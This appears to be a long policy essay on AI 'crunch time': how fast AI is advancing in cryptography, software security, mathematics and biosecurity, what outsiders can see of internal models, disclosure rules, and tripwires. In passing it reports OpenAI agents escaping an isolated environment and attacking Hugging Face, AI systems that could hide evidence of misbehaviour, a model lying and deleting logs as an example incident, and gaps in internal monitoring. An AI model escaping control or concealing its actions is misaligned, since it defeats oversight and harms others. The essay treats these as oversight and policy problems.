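The lattice papers raise a different problem, because an organisation that switches quickly might choose a method that later fails. The review panel therefore recommends designing systems so that operators can replace the algorithm without rebuilding everything around it. This costs more at first but shortens y for any future switch.

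Public-key cryptography meets both conditions for a window. In about a year, AI went from failing at basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed, while institutions need four to ten years to switch to new cryptography. The harm from stolen messages and unsuitable hardware is also expensive or impossible to undo.

### Software security

Most attackers look for mistakes in software and never need to break encryption. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first.

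Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. If other developers stayed on the trend, they would have reached the same ability around November, so the restriction gave defenders several months at most. Anthropic itself released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

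Companies and governments openly described this period as a window. In August, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Their letter called it "the defenders' window" because AI was also helping to fix weaknesses that had built up over years. Some signatories sell security products or AI models, so they had a commercial interest in the warning. But OpenAI also gave up some sales by acting on the danger. In September, it announced that its Astra model had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and at first it let only trusted testers use the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

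Statistics on software flaws are easier to check than warnings. By mid-November, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), from the French technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. But attackers exploited only about 1.4% of the flaws.

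The danger could grow even if that share stays steady. If the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too, from at most about 700 to about 1,400. Attackers could also get faster without changing the share. Attackers who need two days to exploit a new flaw are more dangerous than attackers who need two months, even if they exploit the same number.

A backlog of unfixed flaws is a more direct indicator, because it compares how fast AI finds flaws with how fast people fix them. If AI finds 1,000 serious flaws a month and maintainers fix 400, the backlog grows by 600 a month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that the company had reported to maintainers. About 4% of the total was marked as fixed.

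This figure probably overstates the problem. Maintainers may fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, and they may reasonably ignore minor ones. Large companies can also fix flaws much faster than volunteers. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). The age of the oldest serious unfixed flaws would be a better indicator than the total, since a large backlog does little harm if maintainers clear it within days.

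AI is outpacing many of the institutions that maintain software, but decisions about software are easier to reverse than decisions about cryptography. A company can patch a program within days and withdraw a faulty patch just as quickly. Publishing a capable model for anyone to download is the exception, because nobody can recall the copies.

### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

The pace has changed most in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four, so the recent annual rate is 16 times the record and more than 60 times the previous average.

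The ranking may make earlier progress look slower than it was, because papers could mention a problem less often once someone has solved it. But this effect could explain such a large difference only if it hid most past solutions. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI was not just searching for counterexamples.

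Institutions have begun to respond. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public, carry the authors' names, and must include a video of an author explaining the work. Despite the limit, the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences.

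Some theory faculty also want hiring committees to consider no more than three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onwards, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Decisions like these are good evidence that a field has changed, because institutions rarely accept such inconvenience because of speculation alone. They are less useful as an early warning, since they come only after the old procedures have started to fail.

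Checking results is part of the difficulty. Alongside the HAWK result, Anthropic published an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Claude found the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Machine-checked proofs can save much of this time, but Green points out that an expert still has to make sure the computer has checked the right statement.

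Mathematics clearly meets the speed condition but mostly fails the reversibility condition. STOC can drop its rules in 2028 if they work badly. Careers are harder to repair, since a student who leaves the field may not return. Still, a slow response by universities would not cause the lasting damage that stolen secrets can. AI's results in mathematics matter more as a warning for cryptography, which depends on certain mathematical problems staying hard. AI systems had resolved several well-known conjectures by late July, so anyone who had made this connection could have begun to worry about public-key cryptography before the HAWK result.

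### Biosecurity

Defences against disease take much longer to produce than software. A company can send the same patch to a million computers in a day, but a factory has to make each mask and each dose of vaccine. This is why Cotra's stockpiles are slow to build.

Faster design alone might help little, as the COVID-19 pandemic shows. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later. Clinical trials, manufacturing and review took nearly all of that time, so an AI system that designed the same vaccine in an hour would have saved about two days.

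Suppose a government waits for a sign of danger before it starts stockpiling 600 million extra masks, and factories can supply 25 million a month on top of normal demand. The stockpile would take 24 months to build. If a dangerous AI capability gives nine months of warning, the government will have 225 million masks when the danger arrives, or 38% of what it needs. If it had paid for spare production lines before the sign appeared, tripling the extra output, it could wait for the sign to start stockpiling and still finish in eight months.

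Signs of crunch time are also harder to detect in biology than in cryptography. Anyone could confirm the attack on HAWK within hours by running Anthropic's code, but nobody should make a dangerous pathogen to find out whether AI helps. Researchers have to rely on written tests and trials with harmless organisms, which are less conclusive. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking whether AI makes existing safeguards less effective, which is a better question than how well it scores on biology tests.

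In May 2025, Anthropic acted on incomplete evidence when it introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. A company can switch on such safeguards quickly once it has developed them, so it can reasonably wait until the evidence is suggestive. Governments have to start building factories and stockpiles earlier, while the evidence is still weak. A false alarm about biological weapons would waste less money than one in most other domains, because masks and spare vaccine capacity are also useful in natural pandemics.

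### What one domain implies for the whole field

The windows in cryptography and software security are evidence that general-purpose AI has become more capable, but they are not independent, because Claude Mythos Preview played a part in both. In both fields, as in mathematics, a computer can often check the answer, so sudden progress there is only weak evidence of similar progress in work that is harder to judge, such as choosing research ideas in AI.

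Single-domain windows would also appear in many futures without a general crunch time. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she thinks AI will probably be able to beat the best experts at all remote work in the early 2030s, and that she expects narrower and weaker systems to have changed many areas before then. Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect change to come one sector at a time. Suppose the chance of seeing a single-domain window within two years is 90% if a general crunch time is approaching and 60% if it isn't. Seeing one would then raise the probability of a general crunch time from 20% to only 27%.

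Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers that bear more directly on the whole field. They say planners should rethink any assumption that AGI is far away if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The HAWK result and the solution of famous mathematical problems meet neither condition.

Crunch time in one domain can still make a general crunch time more dangerous. If AI makes it easier to break into computer systems, attackers could steal the most capable models from the companies that built them. A company or government that wanted to slow AI development would then have less control over its pace, because others would already have copies.

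## Who can see the signs, and what can stay hidden?

Governments can respond to faster AI research only if they know about it, and most of the people who would notice it first work at AI companies. Staff can use a new model as soon as its training ends, while customers wait until the company has tested it, added safeguards and decided to sell it. Outsiders therefore can't see the early effects on research, such as quicker experiments and higher scores on internal tests.

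METR's investigation of Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn about a new model months after staff could have started using it. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026. When METR published its findings on 5 November, staff could have been using the first of them for more than three months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a lag that long means the best AI inside a company has a horizon almost twice as long as the best AI outside it. Mowshowitz noted that without data on the unreleased models, Anthropic's acceleration could have looked like a single jump.

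### Why a leader might keep its best system

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra describes how the gap between internal and public AI systems could widen. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the leading company is so far ahead that it keeps its best systems for itself and sells products only slightly better than its rivals'. Suppose the rivals' best product gains one point a month on some capability scale, while the leader's internal systems gain two. If the leader always sells something one point better than its rivals do, public scores rise by six points in six months and its internal scores rise by twelve. Someone who tracked only public models would see no acceleration. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers, and 17 expected companies or governments to reserve their most advanced systems for internal use.

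One reason for a company to keep a model private is competition. Once a model is on sale, rivals can test it, train their own models on its answers, and learn which abilities are within reach.

Limited computing power is another motive for a company to use its AI internally instead of serving customers, because a chip can't serve a customer and run an experiment at once. In Greenblatt's model of software progress, doubling both research labour and R&D compute doubles the pace of progress. Extra chips add little labour while people do most of the research, but once AI does most of it, chips can supply both labour and compute, so a company has much more to gain by moving them from customers to its own research.

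Security can also justify holding a model back. Because of Mythos Preview's hacking ability, Anthropic restricted access to it, which reduced the chances of misuse. But a model can do harm even if it is never publicly released. METR warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing just before release is not enough to manage the risk.

Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hundreds of agents eventually joined the attack, which lasted several days. Mowshowitz describes the model involved as internal, so outsiders learned about it because it attacked another company.

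Companies also face strong pressure to release models. Sales pay for chips, and investors want revenue. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest stock market flotation ever. Competition also favours release when the race is close, since a company only a few weeks ahead will lose customers if it waits.

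These pressures probably explain why the public still gets strong models fairly soon. They would weaken if one company had a long lead, enough money, and AI that was more valuable as a researcher than as a product. Secrecy would therefore be most attractive around the start of crunch time, so today's openness is weak evidence that outsiders would see as much later.

### What outsiders get wrong about released models

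Outsiders can misjudge even the models they can use. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high.

Such an error can hide faster research. Suppose a new model performs as well as last year's methods would have with 100 times last year's computing power. If outsiders believe the company used 20 times last year's computing power, they will conclude that its methods became five times as efficient. If it really used only four times as much, its methods became 25 times as efficient, and outsiders have mistaken a research advance for extra computing power. The error does less harm if outsiders overestimate every model by the same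 factor, because their estimate of the growth from one model to the next is still correct.

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed a shared speed limit based on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures its errors, so a lower loss is better. Kaplan objected that reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, can make a model far more capable without changing this number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

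| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including capability tests after training, tracking how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors who work inside the company. He also suggests that companies wait before using a new model to build its successor. If they had to report the model's abilities at the start of that wait, outsiders would get a warning before the model could speed up research.

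### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

METR had far better access than most outsiders, though Lorica notes that its access was not unrestricted. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it cut most of the key evidence. METR had the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. METR said the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

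Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

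This is a good argument for withholding a training technique, since a rival could copy it. It is a weaker argument for withholding evidence of how fast progress is, such as dated internal test scores. Anthropic let METR publish its overall estimate and a chart that included unreleased models. The hardest cases fall between these two kinds of information. For example, to show that AI caused most of the acceleration, METR had to rule out other causes, which requires evidence about algorithms and computing power.

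The terms of outside reviews also vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the risk report, so they had much less to reveal. An evaluator with deeper access may publish a smaller share of what it learns.

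### What Cotra wants companies to disclose

The simplest of several disclosures Cotra proposed in her interview is for each company to publish its best internal test scores every quarter. If a company finished a model in February and released it in September, the public would see its scores by the end of March instead of waiting until September. Cotra would accept scores at launch if companies guaranteed that their internal models were never far ahead of their public ones.

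Companies would give up little by making this change, because they don't treat test scores as very sensitive. But Cotra doubts that scores alone would lead anyone to sound the alarm, because AI scores near the maximum on each set of tests without becoming obviously dangerous.

She therefore also wants reports on how companies use AI internally. These would include the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews, staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, and the results of any internal trials. She thinks the clearest sign would be an observed rise in the rate of new research insights, but this would come very late.

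Anthropic began publishing some figures of this kind in September. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and played some part in more than 90% of it. In one week of July, 6% of the computing power for AI R&D went to safety work. Anthropic also examined more than a billion decisions by its internal agents and found its monitoring had blocked about one in 47,000.

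The 26% figure could become a useful indicator if Anthropic keeps reporting it and doesn't change the definition. A rise to 60% within six months would be a much clearer warning than any single value. But the company decides what counts as "leading" a task, and it can stop publishing at any time. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic calls for more transparency as AI begins to build itself* quotes the company's promise to keep publishing and its call to narrow the gap between what AI companies and the public know.

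Cotra's third request is that companies report their most serious safety incidents, such as a model lying about something important and then covering up the logs. Companies find such incidents embarrassing to report, and they can report only what they detect. In updates from October 2026, METR warns that AI systems could hide evidence of misbehaviour, and describes new weaknesses that two researchers found in OpenAI's internal monitoring. A report of no incidents is therefore reassuring only if the monitoring is good.

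### The public, an agency or a shared body?

Companies have reasons to keep even the pace of their research private. Cotra points out that a company will attract imitators if its research is going unusually fast and may lose investors if it is slow. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, suggested that companies report their pace confidentially to a government agency. He had worked at Australia's Productivity Commission, which can demand almost any document from a company, though he never saw it use that power.

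Cotra thinks this would be better than nothing but much worse than publication. Nobody has settled which measurements matter or how to interpret them, so she wants many scientists to examine the data. An agency with 10 or even 50 people might not understand the evidence quickly enough, or be confident enough to raise the alarm. Publication would also let sceptics change their minds in public. Cotra thinks it would carry great weight if Narayanan looked at the data and concluded that an intelligence explosion was under way.

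A confidential agency can see the evidence that companies have the best reasons to withhold, including the details behind METR's estimate of AI's contribution. She gives this advantage less attention. The two methods could be combined if companies published regular figures on speed and internal use and an agency checked them against confidential records. That would be a narrower job for the agency's staff than deciding by themselves whether crunch time had begun.

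A third party could also collect figures from every company and publish only a combined result. Cotra raised this idea but noted that, with so few leading companies, people could guess who reported what. Suppose three companies report speed-ups that average 1.6. A company that reported 1.2 can work out that the other two average 1.8. If one of those two has already published a figure of 1.9, the third must have reported 1.7.

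The shared body could avoid this by announcing only that at least one company had passed an agreed threshold. This would protect individual companies better, but outsiders would again have to trust a verdict without seeing the evidence.

METR comes closest to playing this role today. In 2026 it ran a risk assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models. Business Standard reports that it has struggled to hire enough researchers. A body that holds several companies' secrets would also be an attractive target for attackers. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

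### What the law requires

No rule in force in December 2026 obliges a company to tell the public that its research has accelerated. Several rules would give officials part of the picture:

| Rule | What companies have to provide | Would it reveal acceleration before a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, sent to a state office | Possibly, but only to officials |
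| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans and reports of serious incidents | Not before it takes effect in January 2027, and then mostly through incidents |
| EU AI Act | Notice of very large training runs, and risk information on models offered in the EU | It would reveal the training run but probably not faster research |
| US voluntary framework | Government access to a model up to 30 days before release | Briefly, and never for a model that stays internal |

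SB 53, which California passed in 2025, comes closest. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, and are exempt from public records requests. Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

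One of the law's two gaps for detecting crunch time is that it defines catastrophic risk by the harm a model could cause, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. A company could truthfully report that this risk was low while its research was getting much faster. METR reached much the same two conclusions about the July models in its review of Anthropic's August report.

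The second gap is that SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold, though Anthropic may well assess them anyway. Better algorithms let a company build more capable models without reaching the threshold, so the law could cover less of the frontier as research speeds up.

Companies also write the safety plans that SB 53 requires them to publish and follow. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticised Anthropic for adopting a separate compliance framework that is weaker than its main safety policy. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin said the compliance framework contained no binding provisions on internal deployment.

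The RAISE Act resembles SB 53 in most respects but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The shorter deadline helps when an internal model attacks someone or escapes its controls, but not when research speeds up without an accident.

Under the EU's AI Act, a company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 training operations. The notice can come before training ends, so it may be the earliest official sign of a large new model. But the Act mainly covers models placed on the EU market. Its preamble exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that kept a research model to itself could therefore argue that it didn't have to notify the Commission.

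The US framework dates from an executive order of June 2026. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) points out that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, yet that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Officials can thus put considerable pressure on companies, but if they get access 30 days before release, company staff would already have been using a model like the first of the three at Anthropic for months. The public learns even less. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the government would not disclose how the framework works.

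The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that Anthropic has proposed a federal law requiring companies to publish their test findings and routinely admit independent evaluators. Regular visits could reveal acceleration early if the evaluators saw unreleased models and could publish what they found. Mowshowitz notes that the draft would also override significant parts of state law, so Congress might weaken SB 53 in exchange.

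On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Investor protection rules, not AI law, led to this disclosure. The filing came five days after METR's report, so it confirmed the earlier news more than it gave a new warning. A company that doesn't sell shares to the public would not have to make such a filing.

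### Evidence that outsiders can check

METR has published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. Its recent work shows how this can be done. METR investigates a specific question inside a company, publishes its conclusions, and states which evidence the company removed and how much the conclusions depend on that evidence.

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, made a fuller case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Much of the debate at the time was about having outside evaluators verify companies' safety claims. She objected that these claims are too vague to verify and leave out important questions. She argued that evaluators should instead work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about the risk, gathering evidence to test them, and publishing as much of that evidence as possible. Readers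 would then have to trust evaluators only to tell the truth, and could judge the interpretation for themselves.

She also expects publication to help AI companies learn from one another. Companies have tried to share safety evidence privately but found it very difficult, so they mostly learn about each other's methods from published papers and reports. Publication also makes it easier to notice when an evaluator is incompetent or too friendly to the company.

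METR's report on Anthropic falls well short of this standard, because readers cannot reconstruct its most important steps. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, but she thinks METR came much closer to the standard in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, where a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. An attack is probably easier to document publicly than a research speed-up, because evidence of the agents' actions need not reveal how to train a better model.

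The AI Futures Project goes much further in its *Plan A*, which Cotra discusses in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). The plan proposes an arms control agreement between the United States and China that would let everyone see almost anything that any AI researcher can see. This would make an acceleration impossible to hide, but it would also let everyone copy the methods behind it. The plan therefore depends on joint regulation that can stop people from using those methods. A company that adopted this policy alone would only help its rivals.

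Shorter delays would be useful even without more openness. METR's investigation took 11 weeks, about a fifth of a 12-month window. ETV Bharat reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI support placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of employees. Evaluators already there could notice a change within weeks, but the public would benefit only if the evaluators could announce it without the company's permission.

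### Leaks and whistleblowers

When Wiblin asked whether news of an intelligence explosion would leak out anyway, Cotra thought it very plausible. People in San Francisco who know AI company staff already hear about some developments early. But she doubts that rumours heard at parties could persuade officials in Washington, London or Brussels to take costly action, partly because they would need information that everyone knows everyone else has seen.

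Rumours also change as they spread. An official who acted on November's rumour about 2,048-bit RSA would have been responding to a discovery that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported.

Employees can also speak openly. In 2026, 1,224 of them signed a public letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* reports that Anthropic's chief executive and senior figures at OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the letter.

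The letter is better evidence than a rumour because so many insiders signed it. It also appeared more than a month before METR's report. But it contains no measurements, and people could have signed it whether they expected automation in six months or in five years. It also doesn't show that staff would speak out against their employers' wishes, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

SB 53 gives some protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. A researcher who notices only that results are arriving twice as fast might not be protected, since faster research is legal and may not yet pose a specific danger. Someone who told a journalist would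 have even less protection, because the law covers only reports to managers and officials.

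## Would a sign lead anyone to act?

Even a sign that everyone can see may not lead anyone to act. People may doubt what it means, wait for others to move first, or worry about looking foolish if nothing happens. In 2017, Yudkowsky argued that this would happen with AGI. A fire alarm makes it socially safe to leave a building, but he predicted that no event short of AGI itself would make it socially safe to act on the belief that AGI is near.

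### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky relied on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire in a small room while the experimenters let smoke in through a vent. The result depended on who else was there:

| People in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
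| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Being with others made the students much less likely to act, although eight groups is a small sample.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so people try to seem calm while they watch how others react. Because everyone does this, they all take the general calm as a sign of safety. He points out that smoke from under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. People leave for the alarm because it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving.

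He gave several reasons not to expect an equivalent for AGI:

- Even the inventors of a technology can misjudge how close it is. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. He produced one in 1942.
- The best-informed researchers determine when a breakthrough comes. Most other experts will still see no way to do it, and will honestly tell the public so.
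- Research always feels difficult to the people doing it, because nobody pays experts to do what has become easy.
- Each success has two explanations. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned partly that AI had advanced and partly that chess requires less general intelligence than they had thought.

Yudkowsky also described a conference panel where most speakers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two answered, both hesitantly. He concluded that their confidence about the distant future did not come from any worked-out model of progress.

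He proposed a test for anyone who feels too uncertain to act. A person who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date imagines that everyone else gives the same figure and agrees on what to do about it. If acting then seems much easier, uncertainty about AI was not what held them back.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that fire alarms work this way. People often ignore them. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, a participant sitting with actors stayed in the room while a smoke alarm rang. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979, all in the restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks alarms mostly help by waking people who are asleep, providing evidence that nobody can dismiss as one person's nervousness, and allowing an authority to order everyone out.

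She also questions whether embarrassment explains the original result. Students who had not reported the smoke said they took it for steam, smog or a "truth gas". In an earlier study by Darley and Latané, people were slower to help a stranger who seemed to be having a seizure if they thought others could also hear it, even though those others could not see their reactions. People in a group may also be right to treat their companions' calm as information.

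Other research suggests that groups are not always so passive. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a study of video recordings from several countries, which found that bystanders usually intervene in real public fights and that someone is more likely to help when more people are present. But a fight is easy to recognise, while evidence of faster AI research is more like the smoke because it has several innocent explanations.

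Grace's main point is that societies often act on a danger without any single alarm:

- **The ozone layer.** A small number of researchers became concerned first. In 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences reported that the evidence strongly supported them, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible.
- **Genetic engineering.** Concern about some experiments spread from a few biologists until it led to the Asilomar conference of 1975, although other scientists objected throughout.
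- **Climate change and Covid.** Many people took precautions while others thought them excessive, and general agreement never came.
- **Nuclear weapons.** The bombing of Hiroshima was the nearest thing to a fire alarm, but it was unclear what the equivalent of leaving the building would be.

In her account, concern grows through evidence, discussion and a few people willing to risk embarrassment. This is encouraging, but the process can be slow. Governments didn't agree on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, until 1987, which was 11 years after the Academy's report. If the window for AI lasts about 12 months, most of this process has to happen before the window opens.

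Events up to 2026 partly support both views. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a public letter about the possible automation of AI research, and Britain's prime minister warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. People can now voice this concern without seeming eccentric, and no single event caused the change, which fits Grace's account. But people still don't agree on what to do about it, as Yudkowsky predicted.

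Public opinion can also move quickly. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that an alarm about an intelligence explosion might have to work like Joe Biden's disastrous debate in 2024, which led to weeks of argument and then his withdrawal from the presidential election. Millions of people watched the debate and could judge it for themselves, but few could judge a chart of an AI company's research speed. The public would depend on experts to interpret it, and the experts might disagree.

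Grace ends by noting that someone decided in advance how much smoke should set off a fire alarm and what people should do when they hear it. She proposes doing the same for AI by choosing measurable thresholds early, getting respected institutions to agree on the precautions that should follow, and publicising how close AI is to each threshold. A person can write such a rule years ahead without looking frightened, and the people who later follow it are only doing what it requires.

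### Tripwires and their problems

A tripwire is a rule that commits an organization to a specific action if a specific sign appears. For example, an AI company might promise that if AI leads more than half of the company's research for three months, the company will admit outside evaluators within two weeks.

Besides sparing people embarrassment, committing in advance saves time during the window, when weeks matter. It lets people argue about the threshold before they know which company will have to stop. It also makes a milestone harder to explain away after AI has reached it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the company's safety policy, says the company adopted the policy for a similar reason. It wanted a way to handle dangers that did not yet exist but could emerge quickly.

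The AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were divided on such "red lines", and even supporters saw difficulties. One is that the more precisely someone defines a threshold, the less closely it tracks the danger. A score on a coding test is easy to check, but AI could reach it without an intelligence explosion being near. "AI that improves itself" is closer to the concern, but one interviewee noted that this definition could cover ordinary software that makes other programs run faster.

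Thresholds are also hard to time. One that is too low blocks useful work, and people learn to ignore it when nothing bad follows, while one that is too high leaves no time to respond. A researcher at a leading company expected any threshold fixed now to look "pretty silly" later, because AI might pass it without much consequence. Some interviewees also thought that enforcement would require intrusive surveillance. Five interviewees clearly preferred rules that make companies report what they are doing.

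Sarma and colleagues are cautious for a different reason. AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to stay hard for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They therefore advise against tying indicators to automatic responses. They propose two triggers, one for software projects lasting several weeks and one for the automation of AI research, but only to make planners reconsider their assumptions.

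Even these triggers are hard to apply. Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research but plays some part in more than 90%, so whether more than half is "substantially automated" depends on how large a role Claude must play for the work to count. The software trigger is clearer. If "several weeks" means at least 80 working hours, public models will reach it around May 2027 on METR's latest trend, though with only a 50% success rate.

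The lack of response to past milestones is weak evidence against tripwires, because nobody had promised to act if AI passed a law exam. A better test is what companies did as AI approached thresholds they had set themselves.

### Anthropic's threshold

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic's safety policy once required the company to stop training a model that reached certain capabilities unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

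Opinions on the change differ. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that admitting the limits of a promise is better than keeping one the company would not honour, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The online essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. A personal post from inside the company, also called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. That is a fair description of the policy's text, but it also means that the tripwire was never binding.

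Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, still contains a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic counts it as met in either of two cases:

- **Replacement.** Its models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five.
- **Acceleration.** The company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, and likely that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

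The normal rate means progress without much help from AI. The new pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If better methods and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9).

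Nobody can measure progress as precisely as this definition requires. METR considered speed-ups of both 1.3 and 3 times possible for Anthropic, which in the same example would correspond to annual gains of about 17-fold and 729-fold.

Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on its expectations and not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this, since expecting a doubling is enough. This wording makes the threshold more useful as a warning, because a company that waits for proof may declare too late, but outsiders cannot check a company's expectations.

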